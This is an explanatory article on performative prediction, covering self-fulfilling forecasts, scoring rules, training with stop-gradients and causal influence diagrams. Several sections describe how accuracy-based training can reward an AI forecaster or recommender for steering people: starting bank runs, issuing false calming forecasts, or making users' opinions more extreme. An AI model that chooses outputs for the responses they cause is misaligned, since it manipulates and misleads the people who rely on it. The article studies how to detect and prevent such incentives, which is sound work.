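# Predicting another agent's response versus acting to cause it

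## Forecasts of agents who react to them

A performative forecast is one that changes the chance of the event it describes. Forecasts of elections, prices, traffic and crime often do this, unlike forecasts of comets, because the people they concern can learn of them and react. The forecaster is the person or computer system that makes the prediction, and the target agent is the person, group or machine whose behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that where target agents react, a forecaster can predict well by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

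Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A bank with the same finances may well fail if the newspaper prints a high chance of a run, because worried depositors withdraw their savings, but stay open if it prints a low chance, because most depositors leave their savings alone.

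Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish between several things that could be happening at this newspaper. First, the system may predict what depositors will do. Its data may show that people in this town panic easily, and it may account for that when it estimates the chance of a run. An analyst at a rival firm could make the same prediction and never publish it, so predicting what depositors will do doesn't by itself cause them to withdraw their money.

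A published forecast that a bank will fail changes what depositors do, whether or not the forecasting system has any information about how readers react. Even a system that assumed its forecasts had no effect on the bank would still start a run if enough people believed them.

Training can also reward a system for influencing what it forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's engineers grade the system on accuracy and adjust it to raise its grades. A confident forecast that comes true earns a higher grade than a hedged one, so a number that pushes the town firmly one way earns a higher grade than one that leaves the matter open. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed in a model of expert advice that standard rules for grading forecasts can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. Still, the engineers' adjustments may never have led the system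 to the number that would earn the higher grade.

None of this amounts to inducement, which means producing an output because of the response it will cause. The system induces a run if it prints the high number because of the run that will follow, or because of the grade the run will bring. This doesn't require a conscious plan. A search procedure would qualify if it compared candidate numbers by what each would make depositors do, then printed the one that ranked highest.

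Asking whether the system would have printed a different number if nobody could read the paper is an imperfect test for inducement. Without readers there would be less panic and a lower true chance of a run, so even a forecaster interested only in being right would change its number. This forecaster differs from one trying to induce a response in its reason for preferring one number to another, which is hard to infer from its outputs.

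### Why a perfect record settles little

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of a bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and by the end of the week the rumour is true. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along, even though the bank was solvent and would have survived for years without the rumour.

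Suppose the newspaper's system forecasts forty bank failures and all forty happen. The system may have identified banks with weak balance sheets. It may have misjudged sound banks, which then failed because the forecasts frightened their depositors into withdrawing their money. Or it may have chosen its forecasts because they would start panics. The record would be the same in each case, so even four hundred correct forecasts would not show which explanation is right.

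A predictor's accuracy can improve solely because its predictions influence people. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when a predictor has already guessed the choice. After each round, the players saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI followed a fixed policy and did not learn from the players, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The players' behaviour diverged according to which policy they faced, so the rise is better explained by the predictions than by a general drift in habits. The effect was modest, but the predictor did not induce it, because a fixed policy cannot adapt its outputs to the responses they bring.

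Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, traces the difficulty to two causal stories with the same outcome. In one, a student has talent, the teacher notices it, and the student does well. In the other, the teacher merely believes the student has talent and so teaches the student better, and the student does well as a result. The stories differ only in what would have happened if the teacher had believed something different. The student would still have done well in the first story but not in the second, so a record of what actually happened can't show which story is true.

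### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought the problem was fatal to economic forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that he argued in a 1928 book that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcomes it described. Natural events do not respond to forecasts in this way. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to travel to Dover, Moriarty will go there. Holmes, expecting this, should get off early, but Moriarty, expecting that, should do the same, and so on without end.

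One of Morgenstern's targets was the Harvard Economic Service, which issued monthly forecasts from indices of speculation, business and money. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro repeat a story that the economist James Tobin heard from a Harvard professor, W. L. Crum. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Service saw that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum could find no cause for it in current business conditions, and he also feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential body could do harm. The story has passed through several people, but it helps distinguish inducement from self-fulfilment. A forecaster who softens a number to keep the public calm has chosen it for its effect, and that is inducement even if the number turns out false. A forecast can also fulfil itself without having been chosen for its effect.

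Grunberg and Modigliani formally answered Morgenstern a generation later, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon, who wrote about election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which may. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

A published forecast can be accurate even when agents react to it, under the mild condition that the probability of the event varies continuously with the forecast. The reaction function f gives the true probability f(p) of an event once the forecaster has issued forecast p. A forecast that is accurate after agents react to it is a fixed point of this function, where f(p) = p. Suppose we plot f in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability from 0 to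 1 up the side. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate after publication.

An accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a case where this condition fails. In its stylised example, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, while a forecast of one half or less leads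 to many. No forecast is accurate under this policy, so Morgenstern was right in at least this case.

Even where an accurate public forecast exists, the forecaster may not know enough to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used the theory of markets under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

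The kind of reaction also matters. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic can empty the road. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. In Palacio-Vera's model, when everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not, because publishing the prediction can settle an outcome that was not yet determined.

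The 1954 proofs establish that at least one accurate forecast exists, but not that there is only one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, three different forecasts of a bank run would each come true, one low, one middling and one high. A newspaper that resolves to print only accurate forecasts must still choose among them, and its choice helps determine whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues say that ideally a very capable forecasting system would not think about how to influence the world at all, and that failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

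### What is wrong with a true forecast that made itself true

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that there can be grounds for complaint about a self-fulfilling forecast even if it was accurate and the outcome was not bad. A typical self-fulfilling prophecy begins with what they call a process mistake, which is to treat something as independent of one's own activity when one's activity influences it. They describe such mistakes as "errors without error signals", because the forecast's accuracy hides them.

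In the main illustration, police captains in one city receive daily predictions of crime hotspots. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where more officers record more crime, and after a month the predictions look good. Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not the number of patrols, and finds that the predictions fail. Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so few remain to record any crime, and the predictions fail there too. Rotation and Avoidance therefore have a reason to call the data scientists, while Deployment has a reason to trust the predictions more. If the inflated crime figures go back into the model, the error will carry over into next month's predictions.

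In this example, the number of recorded crimes could have changed without any change in the number of crimes committed. King and Mertens distinguish responses to a prediction that change the thing predicted from responses that change how it is measured. Anyone who checks forecasts against records has to consider both.

King and Mertens hold that most self-fulfilling prophecies are unintended. In one example they describe, which involves no mistake, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of the prognosis, and the patient dies. The doctors foresaw the death and their decision contributed to it, but they did not give the prognosis in order to cause it. The death also makes it impossible to learn whether the prognosis was wrong.

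Forecasters sometimes influence outcomes intentionally. A forecaster can make an insincere prediction expecting others to believe it, though King and Mertens add that this works only while some of them don't know what the forecaster is doing. Once everyone understands that the "prediction" is a means of producing the outcome, it is closer to a plan than a prediction. The complaint about hidden error therefore applies to every kind of influence, and inducement often, though perhaps not always, adds deception. For example, a system that picked the calmer of two accurate forecasts for the bank would steer depositors while telling them something true.

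### Scores, interventions and the available evidence

People who reward forecasters usually use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report their true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. For example, if the penalty is the squared error, someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects the lowest average penalty, 0.21, from saying 70%. The expected penalty rises to 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

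Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit version of the proviso to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. This holds for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts of what depositors will do, because depositors can react to the forecast. The assumption matters for AI because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, developers train large language models using a standard proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed. The assumption holds when a model trains on a fixed archive of text, because its guesses cannot change the text. It can fail when the outcomes used to score the system depend on what it said.

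Testing whether a forecast has any effect requires an intervention, usually written do(X = x), which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If an archive shows that bank runs follow gloomy forecasts, the forecasts may have caused the runs or only anticipated them. Printing forecasts at random and watching how depositors respond would be an intervention. Biggs describes a medical version in which doctors give one group of patients a painkiller openly and another group the same drug covertly through a drip. The difference in pain between the groups measures the effect of believing that one is being treated. Subjects who suspect a trick respond less, so Biggs treats the results as a lower bound on the effect of belief.

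Randomising the forecast shows only whether it influences the agent. To test for inducement, an experimenter has to change something on the forecaster's side. One way is to find a case where two forecasts would each prove accurate, change only what the forecaster gains from each outcome, and see whether the forecaster chooses whichever forecast brings the larger gain.

An AI system's incentive to influence a target agent is present when doing so would raise the system's score, revealed when training can find that behaviour, and pursued when the system engages in it. Mathematical work can establish that an incentive is present, given assumptions about how target agents react. This work includes the study of causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and what it is rewarded for. Controlled experiments can show that training finds the behaviour, and sometimes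 that a system engages in it, though they usually use simulated users or small artificial tasks. Observation of deployed systems involves real people and real stakes, but researchers can seldom vary what the system gains from a response. A company's product may also shift its users' behaviour whether or not anything in the system selected its outputs for that purpose.

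## What rewarding accuracy favours when forecasts change outcomes

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a source the model cannot affect. A lender fits a model to past borrowers and expects next year's applicants to resemble them. But applicants who find out what the model penalises may change what they put on the form, or how they handle their money, and then the lender's model has changed the data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a framework for such cases, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later set out in their survey. The framework pairs each model the lender might deploy with its own distribution of data, meaning the mix of applicants and repayments the lender would see with that model in use. Deploying a model with adjustable settings θ produces the distribution D(θ).

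The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model produces, so an engineer who collects fresh data and refits will get the same model back.

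Engineers can check for stability with data they already have, but to check for optimality they would need to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though a different model might do better once people had responded to it.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a company uses model φ and is thinking of switching to model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the performative risk of θ as a sum:

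PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the loss θ would have on people as they behave today. The bracket is the change in that loss once people have adapted to θ. The company can lower the first part by learning more about its customers, and the bracket by steering them towards behaviour that suits its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the extent to which a company can steer people its performative power.

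A forecaster who issues a single probability p for an event faces the same two routes. If f is the reaction function and the penalty is the squared error, the expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

and its derivative with respect to p is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p)

The first term treats the chance of the event as fixed. It is zero when the forecast is accurate, and otherwise the loss falls as the forecast moves towards the true probability. The second is the steering term, with its sign reversed because a loss is a negated score. It multiplies f′(p), the rate at which the event's chance rises with the forecast, by 1 − 2p, the rate at which the loss rises with the event's chance. A forecaster who has said 30% therefore does better if the event becomes rarer, and the reverse is true at 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the derivative splits in this way for every differentiable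 proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes.

### A forecast of empty pumps

Suppose a town's website forecasts the chance that the petrol station will run dry at the weekend. If the forecast is 0%, drivers fill up as usual and the pumps run dry 20% of the time. If the forecast is 100%, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the pumps run dry 60% of the time. Between these extremes, the actual chance rises linearly with the forecast p, according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

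The website's engineers could retrain by setting each forecast to the frequency of empty pumps under the previous one. If they begin at 80%, the pumps run dry 52% of the time, so the next forecast is 52%. The frequency then falls to 41%, 36% and 35%. The forecasts converge on the fixed point, one third, with each round shrinking the remaining gap to 40% of its size. At the fixed point the forecast is accurate, and the website's expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222.

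If the engineers count the forecast's effect on drivers, the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest, at 0.2, when p = 0. The website then shows a zero chance of the pumps running dry, but they run dry one weekend in five. This false forecast has a lower loss than the only accurate one because it keeps drivers calm, which makes dry pumps rarer and so easier to forecast.

The derivative shows where the advantage comes from. At a forecast of one third, the learning term is zero but the steering term is 0.133, so lowering the forecast reduces the loss. At a forecast of zero, the learning term is −0.4 and the steering term is +0.4, so they cancel. Correcting the forecast to 20% would raise the loss to 0.208, because drivers would react and the pumps would run dry 28% of the time.

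Steering can also lead a forecaster to exaggerate. Suppose warnings work, so that drivers who hear of a likely shortage leave the car at home, and f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. The accurate forecast is now 35.7%, but the forecast with the lowest loss is 38.9%, after which shortages occur 34.4% of the time. In both towns, the forecaster's loss is lower when there are fewer shortages, so drivers might not object to the steering. But the forecaster's and drivers' interests align only because of the numbers chosen, as the bank run example shows.

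### The bank run in numbers

The reaction function that Oesterheld and colleagues use for their bank run is curved:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so only at these three forecasts is a run exactly as likely as the newspaper says. Retraining will not settle at 60% unless it starts exactly there. If it starts just above 60%, a run is slightly more likely than forecast, so the next forecast is higher, and the forecasts rise to 90%. If it starts just below, they fall to 10%.

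| Forecast of a run | True chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The loss does not include the cost of a bank failure. The two forecasts where retraining can settle have the same loss, although the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other. A forecast of 100% has the lowest loss. A newspaper that moved from 10% to 100% would cut its expected loss by 0.036 and raise the chance of a run from 10% to 94.6%.

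The two ways of training can move the same starting forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the newspaper begins at 55%. The true chance of a run is then about 54%, so repeated retraining lowers the forecast until it reaches 10%. An engineer who reduces the full loss in small steps will instead raise the forecast to 100%, because the steering term outweighs the learning term from about 52% upwards. If the forecast starts low, the engineer's method brings it to about 3%, which understates the true risk of about 8%.

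### How far the best report strays from the truth

These examples are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a reaction function drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the report with the best expected score is almost surely not a fixed point, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. At a fixed point the learning term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero. With two outcomes and squared error, this happens only by coincidence, when f is flat at exactly that point or the fixed point is exactly one half.

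Switching to another proper scoring rule does not remove the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point short of certainty, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that has only that fixed point but gives some other report a better score. In their construction, the public nearly believes whatever it hears, so almost any forecast turns out to be nearly accurate. Proper rules give accurate forecasts near at least one end of the scale a better expected score than accurate forecasts in the middle. A forecaster facing this public can therefore improve its expected score by moving its forecast towards such an end, which makes the outcome much more predictable and the forecast only slightly wrong.

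The error can be very small. In one of their constructions, the only accurate forecast is 80%, and the event's probability, f, rises almost as fast as the forecast, with a slope of 0.97. If the forecaster says 0%, the event happens 2.4% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find a discrepancy of 2.4 percentage points and might well call the forecaster honest, even though the forecast made a likely event rare.

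Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for two outcomes and squared error, the best report differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from one half. With a slope of 0.1, the error cannot exceed five percentage points, so forecasters with little influence have little reason to misreport. With a slope of 0.4, the limit is twenty points, which equals the petrol website's error. The bound on the distance between the best report and the fixed point is much weaker, and it becomes uninformative as the slope approaches 1.

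Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how large the errors tend to be by generating 1,000 random linear reaction functions for forecasts over five outcomes and finding the best report for 948 of them. The distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. They describe errors above 5 to 10% as common. The error correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31). The reaction functions were random rather than drawn from real publics, so these figures are better evidence of what scoring rules permit than of what any actual forecaster would do.

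When there are only two possible outcomes, the designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecaster's best report as close to accurate as desired. The error in that report depends on how much the forecaster gains by shifting the outcome, relative to how much it loses by misreporting. Under a scoring rule built from an exponential function, this ratio is the same for every forecast, and designers can make it as small as they like.

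Such a rule has a practical drawback because the stakes vary enormously from one forecast to another. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and that an AI system trained this way might forecast much worse near one half. They prove that every rule that achieves the same accuracy has this defect. Under the rule, the forecaster also still prefers some fixed points to others. In the bank example, an exponential that grows with the chance of a run would favour the 90% forecast, and one that grows with the chance of survival would favour the 10% forecast.

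With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and contour lines on it join forecasts that earn equal scores when accurate. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch of contour. They design a reaction function under which a false report further along the contour shifts the true probabilities towards outcomes on which that report scores well. The smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the strength of the public's reaction.

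### Training that leaves the steering term out

Engineers usually train a network by calculating how a small change in its output would change the loss, and adjusting the network to reduce the loss. If they record the outcome first and treat it as a constant in this calculation, the steering term disappears and only the learning term remains. They can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that uses a quantity's value but ignores how that quantity would have changed. Under this training, the petrol website's forecast moves towards one third. Its forecasts still influence drivers, but the calculation leaves out how changing a forecast would change what drivers do.

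Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They prove that small stop-gradient steps converge on a nearby fixed point if the public's reaction there is weak enough. For prediction models in general, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which repeated retraining converges from any start. The loss must curve sharply enough that each dataset has a clear best model, and people's behaviour must change little when the model does. Each round of retraining then brings the model closer to the stable one, as it did on the petrol website.

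The difference can be modelled as a game in which one player chooses the forecast and another, who always answers accurately, chooses the probability of the event. If they move at the same time, the forecaster has to take the probability as given, and the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first, it can choose its forecast to influence the answer, and it will choose the performative optimum. A prediction market with many small traders resembles the simultaneous game, since no trader can shift the price much. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in such a market end up close to a fixed point.

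They consider stop-gradient systems probably safer than systems that minimise the full loss, because the forecasts are honest and nothing in the training selects a fixed point for making the world more predictable. Which fixed point the system reaches depends on where it starts and on details of the procedure. This gives the bank only limited protection. A system whose first forecasts come from a year of panics may start above 60% and settle at 90%, and an engineer who knows this can determine what happens to the bank by choosing the starting point.

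Ordinary engineering choices can also bring back the steering term. A common reinforcement learning method varies the outputs at random and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. If the petrol website were trained this way, it would try forecasts of 20%, 30% and 40%. Every observed loss already includes the drivers' reaction, so the lowest forecast would have the lowest average loss and the website's forecasts would drift towards zero. The same thing happens if engineers train several versions of a system with stop-gradients and keep the one with the best total score, because this selection rewards influence even though each version was trained without credit for it.

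Some researchers deliberately restore the steering term. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal for the organisation that deploys them, and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats stability mainly as a stand-in for optimality, on the view that whoever deploys a model usually wants the lowest performative risk, though it also gives reasons to prefer stability. Oesterheld and colleagues start from the user of the forecast, who wants to know what is true. They agree with the other researchers on the mathematics but not on whose interests the training should serve.

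A system can follow the steering term without a model of how people behave. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, build a procedure that does this by estimating the learning and steering terms separately. They estimate the learning term from people's current behaviour. For the steering term, they deploy slightly altered versions of the model, one for each adjustable setting, and measure how the original model's loss changes on the people who have reacted to each one. They then take a step, check whether the loss fell by as much as predicted, and take a shorter step if it did not. In their experiments, methods that assume a particular form of response need less data when the assumption is right, but the new procedure still works when no fixed form fits.

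This procedure does not represent a customer's beliefs or motives, so a system without such a representation might still be able to steer. An auditor allowed to run trial deployments could use the same comparison to measure how much a company stands to gain from steering.

### Learning from a public while changing it

Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) revisits a case from the 2020 framework in which an event happens whenever the forecast is one half or lower, and never when it is higher. This has the same structure as the social distancing policy that makes every forecast of infections wrong. If the forecaster refits to the latest outcome each time, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. If it refits to the whole history, the forecasts approach one half and the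 event keeps alternating between happening and not happening, so the forecasts roughly match its frequency over the whole run.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, judged on the same outcomes. If a forecaster runs any such algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more stable the longer the algorithm runs. They assume nothing about how people react.

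Earlier results assumed that small changes in the model have small effects, which is false wherever officials act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin schools that help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and graduation rates there jump at the cutoff. A single stable model may not exist in such cases. Even when people's reactions vary smoothly, finding a stable model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if those reactions are strong.

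Farina and Perdomo think this is one reason common training methods prevent runaway feedback. The reassurance is limited, because hindsight comparisons hold the outcomes fixed and so cannot show that another model would have led the public to respond differently. A newspaper that has settled on 90% for the bank has no regret in this sense.

Real data also shift for reasons unrelated to the forecaster, such as seasons, policies or markets. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models a learner whose data change partly for these reasons and partly because of its own predictions. An auditor who measures steering with a comparison of two trial deployments, like the one Du and colleagues make, would attribute any outside changes between the trials to the model. To avoid this, the auditor would have to run the trials at the same time on comparable groups.

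Influence also makes it harder to learn about people whom the forecaster has not yet reached. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the test but fails on release. The paper proves limits on how large the gap between test and release accuracy can be, but these limits loosen as a greater share of the test group reacts, so the forecaster can guarantee less about everyone else.

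Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres often give training to people whom a model considers likely to stay unemployed, and the training, if it works, makes the prediction false. In a group of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, the records of 1,816 changed within 14 days, and the researchers treat these as the people who responded. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the group by at most 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, where always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this limit, and the fact that only 3% of the group responded accounts for the other 0.29. The true gap may be far smaller. The researchers advise releasing the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later reactions only to estimate how the wider population will shift.

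A forecaster can mislead itself even when its forecasts don't change anyone's behaviour. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe a population in which 90% of people are of one type, 10% are of another, and everyone would repay. The lender's model can only represent how much safer the second type is than the first. With complete data, retraining would set this difference to zero. But a lender that starts with any preference for the second type lends only to that type, sees all of them repay, and retrains to the strongest preference the model allows.

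This would look like a self-fulfilling forecast, although no applicant's behaviour has changed. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about refused applicants' chance of repaying, within the range the lender can justify. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable model, and in a simulation of lending its results came close to those of retraining with complete data.

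### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems about optimal reports assume an expert who knows the reaction function and chooses the report with the highest expected score. They cannot establish whether a trained network is such an expert, because the network may never have produced the outputs that would score well during training.

The opposite failure is also possible. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even if training sets the right incentives on its own examples, the network may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions. Training on an archive cannot rule this out, because when the outcomes are already recorded, a network whose objective is to describe the world will give the same answers as one whose objective is a low loss by any means. Their answers can differ once readers start to react to the predictions, and by then the engineers may have stopped checking.

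Even a forecast of 100% for the bank would not show whether the newspaper's system was predicting the depositors' response or acting to cause it. The system may have learned to round high numbers up by training on years of data about banks whose depositors never saw its forecasts.

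## Finding incentives to influence in causal diagrams

Engineers seldom know the reaction function they need to calculate a steering term, but they usually know what their system observes, what its outputs can affect and what its score depends on. A causal influence diagram records these facts, and a simple check of the diagram shows whether the system could gain by influencing a given variable.

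### Drawing a forecaster and its target

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people use them to make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use causal versions to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training fits it well to its objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this notation to study how to get AI systems to report what they know.

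Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what its designers reward, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node means the system observes that variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

The diagram for the newspaper that forecasts a bank run has six nodes. The bank's finances and the town's temperament (how easily people there panic) both point to the forecast, because the system has data on both. Finances also point to the bank's failure, and temperament points to withdrawals. The forecast points to withdrawals because depositors read it, and withdrawals point to failure. The score depends on what the newspaper printed and whether the bank failed, so the forecast and the failure both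 point to it.

Two routes lead from the forecast to the score:

forecast → score

forecast → withdrawals → failure → score

The learning term comes from the first route and the steering term from the second. The diagram for a rival analyst who never publishes is the same except that it has no arrow from forecast to withdrawals, so only the first route remains.

To calculate with the diagram, an analyst gives every node except the decision a function that sets its value from the nodes pointing to it and random noise. The decision node's function is the system's policy, its rule for turning observations into outputs. With a policy in place, the analyst can intervene, for example by setting withdrawals to zero, and work out the effects.

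### When influencing a variable can pay

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose the system makes its best decision, but one variable, X, behaves as though the system had made some other decision, d. If this changes the expected score, the system's influence on X matters to its score. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

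E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total score, o is what the system has observed, and U(X_d) is the score when X takes the value it would have had under d while the system's actual decision stays the same.

The petrol website achieves its lowest expected loss, 0.2, by forecasting 0%. If the forecast stayed at 0% but drivers behaved as if they had read 100%, the pumps would run dry 60% of the time and the expected loss would rise to 0.6. The two losses differ, so by the definition the website has an instrumental control incentive on drivers' behaviour.

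The graphical test needs none of these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so the swap in the thought experiment changes nothing, whatever the functions are. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove that such a path is enough to permit the incentive. Their proof uses an example in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the reward equals the decision and the system has an incentive to control each variable in between.

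This proof shows only that some set of functions would create the incentive. In a town of perfect contrarians, where a forecast of p makes the pumps run dry with probability 1 − p, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 50%. At 50% the penalty is 0.25 whether or not the pumps run dry, so the website has no incentive to influence the pumps through the drivers' reaction, even though the diagram contains that path.

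This concept is easy to confuse with value of control. A variable has value of control if the system would do better if it could set the variable freely. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) built an early version of the theory on this idea. Carey and colleagues object that value of control overstates what shapes a system's behaviour, because it implies that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

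A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that intervening on the variable would sometimes change the decision. To test for this in a diagram, an analyst deletes the arrows from observations that carry no useful information, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. The best predictor can ignore gender, but it will respond to race through the school, even though race is not one of its inputs.

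The diagram permits the following incentives for the newspaper. The last row adds a variable that the forecast affects but the score does not depend on.

| Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's finances | Yes | Yes | No |
| Town's temperament | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depositors' withdrawals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Next year's subscriptions | No | No | No |

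A response incentive on the town's temperament gives the newspaper a reason to predict depositors' behavior well, while an instrumental control incentive on withdrawals gives it a reason to change that behavior. The newspaper can have both incentives at once and may use the same knowledge to act on both. If it has learned how easily people panic, it can use this to estimate the chance of a bank run or to start one.

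### Clicks and opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme in order to predict their clicks more easily.

In their diagram, the user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which the system consults when it chooses posts. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and on these later opinions, and the designers reward clicks. The path

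posts → influenced opinions → clicks

therefore permits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Posts that stir strong emotions might pay, for example, if it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

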